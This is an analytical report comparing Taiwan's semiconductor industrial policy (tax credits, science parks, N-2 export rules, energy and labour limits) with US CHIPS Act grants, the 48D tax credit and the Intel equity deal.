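- A company can deduct 25 percent of its spending on "forward-looking" research and development from its income tax.
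- It can also deduct 5 percent of what it spends on new equipment for advanced manufacturing processes.
- Each credit can cancel at most 30 percent of the year's tax, and all credits together normally at most 50 percent.
- The company's effective tax rate after credits must not fall below 15 percent. The floor was 12 percent in 2023, and the government could keep it there for 2024.

The statute leaves the spending thresholds to the ministry. Under rules from 2023, a company must spend at least NT$6 billion (about $190 million) a year on research, equal to at least 6 percent of its revenue, and at least NT$10 billion on equipment. It must also hold a "key position" in an international supply chain. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, this means, among other things, that its products go into a supply chain spanning at least two countries. Almost any Taiwanese chip company would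 meet that condition, so which companies qualify depends mostly on the spending thresholds.

For a very profitable company, the 15 percent floor matters more than the caps. Taiwan's standard corporate tax rate is 20 percent, so a company with NT$1 trillion of taxable income owes NT$200 billion before credits. The 30 percent cap would allow a research credit of NT$60 billion, but the company must still pay at least NT$150 billion under the floor, so it can use only NT$50 billion. The same calculation on TSMC's 2025 operating income of NT$1.94 trillion gives a maximum credit of about NT$97 billion, or $3 billion, though this figure is rough because taxable income differs from operating income. TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is about 20 times that amount.

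The 6 percent threshold could also become a problem for TSMC, because its revenue is growing faster than its research spending. According to 张's transcript of the October 2026 earnings call, operating expenses totaled 7.8 percent of revenue in the third quarter. If sales and administration took more than 1.8 points of that, research was below 6 percent. The ministry could lower the threshold, but TSMC would surely do most of this research without the tax break, since its gross margin was 67.7 percent according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

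The credit may have more effect on where a company does its research. TIPLO's *Taiwan Legislature adopts amendment to Statute for Industrial Innovation by three readings*, a law firm's summary, lists keeping core technology in Taiwan among the aims. Only innovation in Taiwan qualifies. Another law firm, Lee and Li, asked whether a project that a company runs in both Taiwan and the United States would lose the credit entirely or keep it for the Taiwanese part. The American credit for chip factories is 35 percent of the investment, while Taiwan's credit for equipment is 5 percent. Taiwan competes for fabs mostly through speed and lower costs.

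### Land, utilities and training

Much of that speed comes from the science parks. Three park administrations, in northern, central and southern Taiwan, acquire land, take it through zoning and environmental review, and arrange water and electricity before a company starts to build. An industry source in SETN's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* (2026) credits help from several agencies for a fab in Kaohsiung that went from announcement to mass production in two years. That figure is right if counted from August 2023, when TSMC chose the site for 2-nanometer chips. TSMC had first announced a fab there, for older processes, in November 2021, so the project took about four years in all, which is still quick for a new site.

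Chiayi, in the south, is a newer example. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how sugarcane fields in Taibao, a city there of about 40,000 people, are becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging sites. In July, the science minister announced three more TSMC packaging plants for Chiayi's science park, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026). Packaging capacity is still tight, so these plants may increase the supply of AI hardware as much as a new fab would.

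A 2021 law lets public universities set up semiconductor colleges with money from companies and the government, under looser rules on hiring and pay. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that seven university semiconductor institutes will receive subsidies for equipment they share through one platform. Two national laboratories also plan a line for testing processes below 1 nanometer. Much of this spending comes from a wider chip program with a planned budget of NT$300 billion (a little over $9 billion) over ten years.

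### Protected technologies and investment abroad

Taiwan uses criminal law to deter theft of its chip technology. Amendments to the National Security Act in 2022 made it a crime to take trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for foreign use, with up to 12 years in prison in the most serious cases. The first list of these technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometers and below and some kinds of advanced packaging. Prosecutors first used these provisions in August 2025, when they charged three people with taking TSMC's 2-nanometer secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker.

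The government relies on reviews of investment abroad to control whether TSMC moves its own technology to its own fabs in other countries, since the law against theft does not prevent this. The older rules required advance approval for any investment abroad above NT$1.5 billion, about $47 million. In April 2025 the legislature rewrote Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation to require approval for investments in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount, with the ministry defining all three categories. The ministry can refuse or attach conditions to an investment that would harm national security or the economy. It can also order corrections afterward and, in serious cases, withdrawal.

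Fines for ignoring these rules go up to NT$10 million (about $310,000), according to Lee and Li. That would not deter a company planning to spend billions, but a withdrawal order would. However, the Cabinet has to set the date when the new Article 22 takes effect, and Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a guide for investors, still described that date as undecided. ASIL's *Corporate Double Exposure*, a legal analysis of the reform, objects that it is unclear how the review criteria fit with the general principles governing the market, so companies can't easily predict a decision.

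The ministry has approved TSMC's investments in Arizona in stages. In July 2026 it approved another $20 billion for fabs and advanced packaging there, its sixth approval for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, which brought the total to $44 billion, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). TSMC's whole plan for Arizona has since grown to $265 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The ministry has approved about a sixth of that, so TSMC will need many more approvals.

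The government has repeated chances to refuse TSMC's large American investments but has yet to do so. When TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in March 2025, the premier said that the government learned the deal was final from the public announcement, although it had been in touch with the company beforehand (Taipei Times, 2025). After TSMC added another $100 billion in July 2026, an opposition legislator asked the economics minister whether the company had even applied for approval (SETN, *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證*, 2026). Refusing an investment that a company has already promised beside an American president would do Taipei a great deal of harm.

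The ministry considers which process a fab will use. It authorized TSMC's second fab in Japan in 2024, but TSMC needed new permission to make 3-nanometer chips there. The ministry approved 15,000 wafers a month in March 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). The ministry would enforce any limit on exported process nodes through decisions like this one.

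### The N-2 rule

The N-2 rule is Taiwan's policy that processes in its companies' fabs abroad should trail those at home by two generations. Article 22 of the statute only gives the ministry the power to refuse. N-2 describes how officials intend to use that power, and they can change it without going back to the legislature. Some press reports, including one by TechSpot, described the 2025 amendments as introducing an "N-1" rule, but the statute doesn't specify a number of generations.

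Taiwanese officials have often changed their position on which chips TSMC may make abroad. In November 2024 the economics minister, J.W. Kuo, said TSMC could not "currently" make 2-nanometer chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*. Two months later Kuo said private companies should decide this for themselves, which Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* took as the end of the limit. In March 2025 another minister said TSMC's new American investment was subject to an N-1 rule, which keeps overseas production at least one generation behind Taiwan's (TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025)). By the end of the year officials were discussing N-2, a two-generation gap, though Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced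 Chip Manufacturing* (2025) still called it a proposal under evaluation.

Sources disagree about the earlier limit, which the Taipei Times (2024) described as two generations and Data Center Dynamics as one. When TSMC started making 4-nanometer chips in Arizona, its newest process in Taiwan was 3-nanometer, so in practice the gap was one generation.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs decides on each investment after consulting other agencies. The National Science and Technology Council keeps the list of core technologies and reviews it every year. Its deputy minister, Lin Fa-cheng, illustrated the N-2 rule by saying that if TSMC makes 1.2- or 1.4-nanometer chips in Taiwan, it may make 1.6-nanometer chips abroad. The example comes from RobotDyn's *Taiwan Ensures Chip Mastery by Holding TSMC's Top Tech Within Borders*, a weak source, but Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* confirms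 the general policy.

Lin's example is puzzling because TSMC's 1.6-nanometer process, A16, is one step behind its 1.4-nanometer process, A14, not two. The example works only if 1.2-nanometer chips are the newest in Taiwan, or if officials count steps differently.

How generations are counted matters a lot for TSMC's plans. N3, N2, A16 and A14 are four generations if every named node counts, but fewer if only larger changes in the transistor count. TSMC calls A14 its second generation of nanosheet transistors, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026), so N2 and A16 together make up the first. The table applies both methods to TSMC's timetable. TSMC plans to make N2 and A16 chips in Arizona by the end of the decade.

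| Production abroad | Newest process at home by then | Steps behind, every named node | Steps behind, N2 and A16 as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 in Arizona, late 2024 | N3 | 1 | 1 |
| N3 in Arizona, third quarter of 2027 | A16, if on schedule | 2 | 1 |
| N3 in Japan, 2028 | A14, if it starts first | 3 | 2 |
| N2 in Arizona, by 2030 | A14 | 2 | 1 |
| A16 in Arizona, by 2030 | A14 | 1 | 1 |

If officials count every node, N-2 allows all of TSMC's plans except A16 in Arizona. If they treat N2 and A16 as one generation, the rule would also block N2 there, and TSMC would have to delay its 3-nanometer production in Arizona until A14 starts in Taiwan. Officials have shown no sign of wanting that delay. Counting every node also loosens the rule whenever TSMC introduces a new name. TSMC has announced two further processes, A13 and A12 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at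 tech symposium* (2026)). Once either is in production in Taiwan, A16 will be at least two names behind the newest, and the rule will allow it in Arizona too.

TSMC has good reasons to start new processes in Taiwan even without the rule. Its main research center is in Hsinchu, and the engineers who developed a process need to be near the first fab while they raise its yield. Fabs abroad also cost more to run. On the October call, TSMC said they would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the next few years, up from nearly 2 in 2026. So the gap between Taiwan and Arizona is poor evidence that the rule has any effect. It would be stronger evidence if TSMC wanted to bring a process to Arizona sooner and the ministry refused.

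The government's language has been cautious. After TSMC's announcement in July 2026, the Cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)), but it did not threaten to withhold approval. Many Taiwanese see the newest fabs as part of the island's protection against attack, and legislators from several parties worry about losing them, so the rule may help the government in domestic politics even if it hardly limits TSMC.

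Accelerators rarely use the newest process, so a two-generation gap is less serious for AI hardware than it sounds. Arizona's factories should be able to make 3-nanometer dies, the kind used in Nvidia's Rubin, from 2027.

### Where TSMC is building

TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction. These are probably the 13 it plans in Taiwan and the five or six abroad, which add up to 18 or 19. The summary above 张's transcript gives 25, which looks like a mistake, since 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) also reports nearly 20. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that in July the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, counted 16 announced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and said the United States would never build that many. Kung may have included plants planned for later years, or some that have since opened.

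About 70 percent of TSMC's new plants are in Taiwan. The company has more than 90 percent of its capacity there now, so Taiwan's share should fall slowly. Plant counts exaggerate the shift because a plant abroad can be small. The figure for the second Japanese fab is 15,000 wafers a month, compared with more than 100,000 at each of the large sites that TSMC calls gigafabs. TSMC's *Company Profile* lists six gigafabs, all in Taiwan.

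TSMC's 2-nanometer fabs are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and the company expects annual capacity for the 2-nanometer family of processes to more than double in 2027. It plans two more 3-nanometer fabs in Tainan, one due in the first half of 2027 and the other a year later. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) also reports the second fab. TSMC is preparing a site in Taichung for its A14 process, with trial production planned for 2027 and volume production for 2028. If Taichung and Arizona both keep to schedule, Taiwan will be making A14 chips before Arizona makes its first 2-nanometer chips.

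### Electricity

Electricity is the most serious limit on building more fabs in Taiwan. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 9 percent of the roughly 280 terawatt-hours consumed on the island. Each EUV machine draws more than a megawatt, and newer processes use EUV for more layers, so TSMC's electricity use grows faster than its wafer output. The rating agency S&P Global projected in 2024 that the company's share could reach 24 percent by 2030. If national consumption were then 300 terawatt-hours, TSMC would need 72, nearly three times as much as in 2023.

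Taiwan shut down its last nuclear reactor, at Maanshan in the south, in May 2025, while this demand was rising. Nuclear plants had supplied about a sixth of its electricity in 2011, but the governing Democratic Progressive Party had long promised to close them. *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, from the newsletter techsoda (2026), calls the island's energy stability a "high-wire act". Imported gas and coal now supply about four fifths of the electricity, which would be a serious weakness in a blockade.

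In August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant. About 4.3 million people voted for it and 1.5 million against, but the yes votes fell short of the quarter of all eligible voters that the law requires. The government softened its position in November, when it accepted an assessment by the state utility, Taipower, that Maanshan and a second plant, Kuosheng, could technically restart. Safety inspections at Maanshan alone should take 18 months to two years, so a restart before late 2027 is unlikely.

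Restarting both plants could supply only about two thirds of the increase in electricity use that S&P's projection implies. Their four reactors have a capacity of about 3.9 gigawatts and could produce around 30 terawatt-hours a year, which is more than TSMC used in 2023. New gas plants and offshore wind farms would have to supply the rest, along with any growth in demand from the rest of the economy.

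So far the government has protected the fabs and restricted other large electricity users. In 2024 Taipower stopped accepting applications for data centers above 5 megawatts in the crowded north. SETN reports that a proposed change to the energy law would make large users build their own generation and storage. One legislator described the proposal as preparing for war. TSMC could afford to build its own generation and storage far more easily than a smaller manufacturer could.

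### Water, land and engineers

Taiwan runs short of water only in some places and some years. TSMC used about 156,000 tonnes a day in 2019, and despite later growth it still uses well below 1 percent of the national total, while agriculture takes about 70 percent. But Taiwan depends on typhoons to fill its small reservoirs, and no typhoon made landfall in 2020. In the drought that followed, the government stopped irrigation on more than 70,000 hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers, while TSMC trucked in water and kept its fabs running. TSMC has since built plants to treat wastewater and aims to replace more than 60 percent of its fresh water with reclaimed water by 2030. Reclaimed water costs more, but water is a small part of a wafer's price.

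Mountains cover most of Taiwan, so new plants compete with farms and towns for land on the western plain. In 2023, TSMC gave up a site in Longtan, near Hsinchu, that it wanted for its most advanced fabs. The science park's expansion there would have covered nearly 160 hectares, most of it privately owned, and residents protested against expropriation. TSMC chose Taichung instead, where the local science park expanded onto a golf course. In Chiayi, builders had to stop work on one packaging plant in 2024 after finding possible archaeological remains, and TSMC moved ahead with the neighboring plant.

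A shortage of engineers will take longest to fix. TSMC employed about 91,000 people worldwide at the end of 2025, mostly in Taiwan, and planned to hire about 8,000 there that year. About 199,000 people were born in Taiwan in 2008, and they will reach 22, a typical age for finishing a first degree, in 2030. Hiring 8,000 people a year is equivalent to hiring 4 percent of everyone born that year. Taiwan recorded only about 135,000 births in 2024, and the same hiring would equal 6 percent of that group.

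TSMC can outbid other Taiwanese employers for workers, as it has for years, and automation will reduce the number of people each fab needs. Taiwan could also admit more foreign engineers. New university programs can draw students from other subjects into chip engineering, but they can't increase the number of young people. TSMC's fabs abroad add to the strain on staffing because the company sends experienced Taiwanese staff to start them.

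## How the United States pays for chip factories

Factories in the United States had about 37 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and 10 percent in 2022, according to an industry report cited in *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. American capacity grew over those decades, and its share fell only because Asia's capacity grew much faster. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026) mistakenly cites the decline in share as proof that the country makes far fewer chips than it once did. But by 2022 the United States made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale.

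### The cost gap with Taiwan

In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, found that building a fab and running it for ten years costs about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap with Asia to government incentives, and most of the rest to labor, construction and utilities. So if a fab costs $100 in Taiwan and $130 in the United States, incentives account for $12 to $21 of the $30 difference.

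The association was lobbying for subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize what Asian governments pay. Taiwan's tax credit for chip equipment is only 5 percent. Cheap land and utilities in the science parks would have to be worth a lot for the total to reach the study's estimate.

Machinery makes up most of a fab's cost, and suppliers such as ASML charge about the same for it everywhere. Building costs vary far more. TSMC said in 2023 that construction cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, because of wages, permits, safety rules, inflation and inexperience.

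Estimates of how much more a wafer costs to make in the United States than in Taiwan vary widely. Morris Chang said in 2022 that chips from TSMC's old fab in the Pacific Northwest cost 50 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights put the difference for TSMC's new Arizona fab below 10 percent, since labor is less than 2 percent of a wafer's cost in such an automated plant. The newer estimate is more relevant to AI chips, although it comes from an outside model rather than TSMC's accounts.

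### How a company gets a grant

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. The Department of Commerce could use up to $6 billion of the factory money to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, because the government has to set aside only what it expects to lose on them. Congress later moved $3.5 billion to Secure Enclave, a program for military chips.

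A company first sent Commerce its construction plans, finances and list of likely customers. If officials liked the project, they signed a preliminary agreement, checked the company's claims and then negotiated a final contract. Commerce opened applications in February 2023, signed its first preliminary agreement that December, and made its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed. GAO reports that Commerce chose 40 projects from 103 applications by July 2025, giving the most weight to economic and national security.

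Officials set the size of each award by estimating how much money would make the project profitable enough for the company to go ahead. They counted the federal tax credit and state and local aid, then tried to keep the grant between 5 and 15 percent of the construction and equipment cost. Including loans, the awards ranged from 4.6 to 38.8 percent of that cost, with a median of 14.2 percent.

A company that understates its expected profit can get a larger grant. To get honest forecasts, the Commerce Department made 27 of the 40 projects subject to profit sharing, under which the company pays the government part of any profit above a threshold. The median threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22 percent. The department set the thresholds well above projected profits and doesn't expect to collect much.

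The company pays for construction up front, and Commerce reimburses part of the cost after each milestone, such as finishing a building or reaching a certain output. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) describes three dates in these contracts. The company faces no financial penalty for missing a milestone's anticipated date, but it loses the payment for that milestone if it misses the due date. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce can demand back what it has already paid.

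Grants also restrict expansion in China for ten years. A recipient may not raise capacity at an advanced fab there by more than 5 percent, or at an older-generation fab by more than 10 percent, with an exception for older chips that mainly serve the Chinese market. Commerce can recover the full grant from a company that breaks the rule. These limits matter to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all have fabs in China.

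### Who got the money

Four companies received 83 percent of the grants awarded by July 2025. The table uses GAO's list.

| Company | Grant | Loan | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | none | Arizona, Ohio, Oregon, New Mexico |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion | Arizona |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | none | Idaho, New York, Virginia |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | none | Texas |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | none | Texas, Utah |
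| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | none | New York, Vermont |
| SK Hynix | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Indiana |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | none | Arizona |

The awards don't match the bottlenecks in AI hardware very well. SK Hynix and Amkor are building packaging plants. Their grants, plus the $500 million of Intel's grant set aside for packaging in New Mexico, total less than 5 percent of the grant money, although packaging has limited accelerator output more than the supply of processor dies has. Memory received a larger share, with about a fifth going to Micron alone.

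By mid-July 2026, the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects. Most of the grant money added in the previous year went to metals and magnets, including $277 million for USA Rare Earth. Ten companies that signed preliminary agreements in 2024 or early 2025 still seemed to be waiting for a final award. The largest of those agreements was for $750 million, with Wolfspeed, a maker of power chips that went through bankruptcy in 2025.

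The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42 percent of the grants awarded by then. But $7.9 billion went to Intel, after Commerce dropped the company's remaining milestones in exchange for shares. The other companies had received only about 22 percent of their grants. Their projects had passed 24 milestones, all by the due date and about half by the earlier anticipated date. Another 125 were still in progress, and nine were past their anticipated dates. The program is therefore slow, but few of its projects are in serious trouble.

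Research has gone much worse. According to GAO, the Trump administration canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided, and had spent about 5 percent of the total. It canceled or paused a national advanced packaging program's awards and had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. GAO also criticized the fraud controls. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports that Commerce had no documented procedures for monitoring them and never considered audits to recover overpayments.

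### The 48D tax credit

The larger subsidy is a tax credit, named 48D after its section of the tax code. It pays back part of what a company spends on buildings and equipment for making chips or chipmaking machines. Any company with a qualifying project gets the credit without negotiating, and the total has no limit. A company that owes no tax can take it as cash, which helps chipmakers that are losing money.

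The CHIPS Act of 2022 created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories. The tax law of July 2025 raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. To qualify, a company must begin construction by December 31, 2026. Under Treasury rules, construction begins when significant physical work starts or when the company has spent 5 percent of the project's cost. The company then has about ten years to finish.

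Suppose a fab requires $20 billion of qualifying spending.

| Subsidy | Share of spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit, property in service by the end of 2025 | 25% | $5 billion |
| Tax credit, property in service from 2026 | 35% | $7 billion |
| Typical grant for a large project | about 10% | $2 billion |
| Credit at 35 percent plus grant | about 45% | $9 billion |

The $7 billion credit reduces the depreciation the company can deduct later. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, this lowers the credit's value by about $1.5 billion.

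The 2020 industry study estimated that an advanced fab costing $20 billion to build could cost around $40 billion over ten years. If so, a 30 percent cost gap with Taiwan comes to about $9 billion, the same as the credit and the grant together. By the industry's figures, then, American subsidies are now large enough to close the gap. If TechInsights is right that American wafers cost less than 10 percent more than Taiwanese ones, the subsidies are too generous.

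The increase in the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent is the hardest part to defend. Commerce had set most grants at the level it thought each project needed, assuming a 25 percent credit. The extra 10 points are worth $2 billion on a $20 billion fab, as much as the grant itself, and companies got them without giving up any grant money. While the Senate was considering a 30 percent rate, Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* argued that a higher rate without a later deadline mostly rewards projects that companies have already chosen to build. Rising construction costs may have justified some of the increase.

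In 2022, the Congressional Budget Office expected the tax provisions to cost $24 billion, which corresponds to $96 billion of investment at a 25 percent rate. TSMC's first $65 billion of investment in Arizona could alone earn $16–23 billion in tax credits, depending on how much of it qualifies and when it enters service. The final cost will probably be several times the original estimate.

Congress had not extended the deadline for the semiconductor tax credit by mid-November 2026. In August, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, Republican Mike Crapo and Democrat Ron Wyden, called for an extension (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). One House bill would extend the credit through 2031 and expand it to cover materials used to make chips. The trade group SEMI (2026) warned that a lapse would threaten billions of dollars in planned investment.

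*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), a November 12 paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should let the credit expire because it subsidizes data centers and the AI build-out. The credit pays for fabs, not data centers, but AI companies buy a growing share of the newest fabs' output. The argument is strongest for TSMC, which has more orders than it can fill and keeps more than two thirds of its revenue as gross profit.

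A lapse would have little effect on fabs already under construction, but it would raise the cost of fabs that companies plan to start building in 2027 or later, including some of TSMC's. Companies therefore have a strong reason to start building by the end of 2026, even if they don't need the buildings yet.

### Shares in exchange for grants

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would bring factories to America more cheaply. Congress left the law in place, and the administration began renegotiating contracts made under it. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that federal money should cover "4% or less" of a project's value.

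TSMC and Micron met that standard by promising to invest more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC's grant fell from about 10 percent to 2.5 percent of its planned investment as the plan grew from $65 billion to $265 billion. At the time of the report, no company had publicly given up any of its grant, and Micron had received another $275 million. The grants will be a smaller share of actual investment only if the companies build what they have promised for the 2030s.

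Intel's renegotiation went much further. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. Intel's finance chief said the deal should discourage the company from selling that business.

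The contract now treats all six of Intel's projects as complete, because the company has spent an amount equal to its grant. One of them is a fab in Ohio that Intel does not plan to open until 2030. Intel is still building it, but the Commerce Department can no longer withhold money if the company stops.

By July 15, 2026, the government's Intel stake was worth about $44.6 billion, GAO found. The paper gain of nearly $36 billion is more than all the grants the government has awarded under the program. Lutnick had defended the policy by saying, "We should get an equity stake for our money," according to Granted AI's *The CHIPS Act Renegotiation*. The Intel deal has given taxpayers a far better return than a grant would have.

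The government's purchase of Intel shares was a poor subsidy for building fabs. A grant lowers the cost of an American factory, but Intel had to give up shares for this money. The government paid about $20.50 a share, a few days after the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to pay $23. Intel could have raised the same amount by selling fewer shares to private investors, if it could find enough of them. The deal did give Intel cash quickly and release it from its project milestones.

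The CHIPS Act allows grants, loans, loan guarantees and other flexible contracts, but it doesn't mention buying shares. The administration treats the government's stake in Intel as part of a renegotiated award that Intel accepted. Intel warned investors that courts, Congress or the administration could void the deal. Because Intel accepted it, a legal challenge may be difficult, since an outsider would have to show a court that the deal had harmed them.

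The government now owns part of Intel while it sets tariffs on other chipmakers, gives them grants and approves their export licenses. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry about inefficiency, politicization and favoritism. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which limits its direct control. But the agreement doesn't stop officials from pressing other companies to buy from Intel.

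The administration has taken shares case by case. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size, and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) in return for a $1.3 billion loan. Two other materials companies, Vulcan Elements and Crucible Metals, made similar deals. A company that GAO does not name changed its existing contract to give the government warrants.

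Taking shares in exchange for grants makes more sense with companies such as these, which may have trouble raising money elsewhere. TSMC and Samsung don't need a new shareholder to finance a fab, so demanding shares would give them a reason to refuse the grant and build less.

### State aid and permits

States and cities offer their own tax breaks, land and infrastructure. New York has promised Micron up to $5.5 billion in tax credits over 20 years and put $200 million into training centers for advanced manufacturing. Ohio offered Intel about $2 billion. Much of this money probably affects only which state gets a fab, not whether the United States does. The Commerce Department counted state aid when it set grants, so generous state aid may also have reduced federal grants without changing the total subsidy.

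Permits add time as well as cost. Congress exempted some CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review in October 2024, but Micron still needed a review because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands in New York. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a broader permitting law that CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) describes as the biggest overhaul in decades. As introduced, the bill would give agencies 180 days to revise their review procedures and let them accept an equivalent state review instead of doing their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It also covered wetlands rules and power lines. Chipmakers may benefit most from the power line provisions, because all fabs need a lot of electricity, while many need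 little federal permission beyond what the 2024 law already removed.

Permits are only one cause of delay. The Congressional Research Service found that companies also postponed projects because federal money arrived late and there were too few skilled workers and customers. Some of these problems have eased. In December 2023 TSMC settled a dispute with Arizona's construction unions over bringing in workers from Taiwan, and demand for AI chips later led it to speed up plans for its second Arizona fab by about a year.

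### Jobs

The best national estimate, from *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026), is that the act created about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related sectors. The paper found mixed evidence of an effect on total employment or economic output in the affected counties.

In the journal version of their paper, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) compared job growth in counties with chip facilities to growth in counties with other high-tech industries, and found a gain of 110 chip jobs per county. They found a gain of 180 jobs per county when they compared counties with fabs, which were due to get most of the money, to counties with other chip facilities. Hiring picked up in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law, so they concluded that companies were anticipating subsidies.

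The global chip shortage could also explain the timing, since it gave fabs good reason to hire in mid-2021 whatever Congress did. Comparing fab counties with other chip counties does not fully rule this out, because the shortage was mainly of fab capacity. The gains may also have been temporary. National chip employment was roughly 200,000 to 205,000 through 2024 and then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*.

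*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper by Wu and Liu, examines employment in Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel are building factories. For each of 11 industries, Wu and Liu combined other counties into a weighted average that had closely followed Maricopa's employment before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They estimated the effect as the difference between Maricopa's employment and that average after TSMC broke ground.

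One study found an average of about 9,700 extra construction jobs and 7,100 extra jobs at suppliers, mostly in wholesale and technical services. The total reached 26,500 in 2025. Chip manufacturing jobs did not rise measurably, because Intel was cutting staff while TSMC hired more than 3,000 people. The result might be better in a place where no chipmaker is cutting staff.

Wu and Liu estimate that each job cost about $550,000 in federal grants, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier stimulus programs cost $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The grant figure may be too high, because multiplying it by 26,500 jobs gives $14.6 billion, about what TSMC and Intel received for all their US projects. GAO lists only about $10.5 billion in grants for their Arizona projects, which would lower the cost to about $400,000 per job. The cost should fall further as more fabs open, but chipmaking uses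 so much machinery that it will remain an expensive way to create jobs, so the case for the subsidies has to depend on the security of chip supply.

### Would companies have built anyway?

Verhoogen rejects the view that the act is corporate welfare. In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, he says the employment results show that companies aren't just taking money for "something they would've done anyway." But the study and Wu and Liu's both measure jobs, and neither estimates how much investment the subsidies added.

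The dates of the announcements are ambiguous evidence of whether the CHIPS Act led companies to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, Intel its new Arizona fabs in March 2021, and Samsung its Texas fab in November 2021, all before the act passed. However, federal officials had been urging companies to build, and several companies expected Congress to help pay. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the act before submitting construction plans in New York. TSMC named uncertainty about its grant as one reason for delaying its second fab, although it had an incentive to say so while negotiating for the grant.

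TSMC's later decisions suggest that grants matter less now. It has added $200 billion to its American plans since March 2025 with no announced increase in its grant. But it also got a higher tax credit and faced the threat of tariffs and strong pressure from American customers, so the expansion doesn't show that TSMC would have come without government policy.

The Commerce Department judges applications to its current program for materials and equipment makers on six criteria, including how much a project needs federal money to be viable. The original rules for fabs had no separate criterion for this, although officials did estimate how much money each project needed.

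The subsidies probably made the first fabs larger and got them built earlier. They seem to have mattered most for companies short of cash, such as Intel, and least for TSMC's recent expansion. No one knows how much of the total investment would have happened without the subsidies, and the 35 percent credit applies to all of it.

### The American share of advanced chips

The Commerce Department predicted that the projects it funded would raise the American share of leading-edge logic production from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28 percent of capacity below 10 nanometers by 2032.

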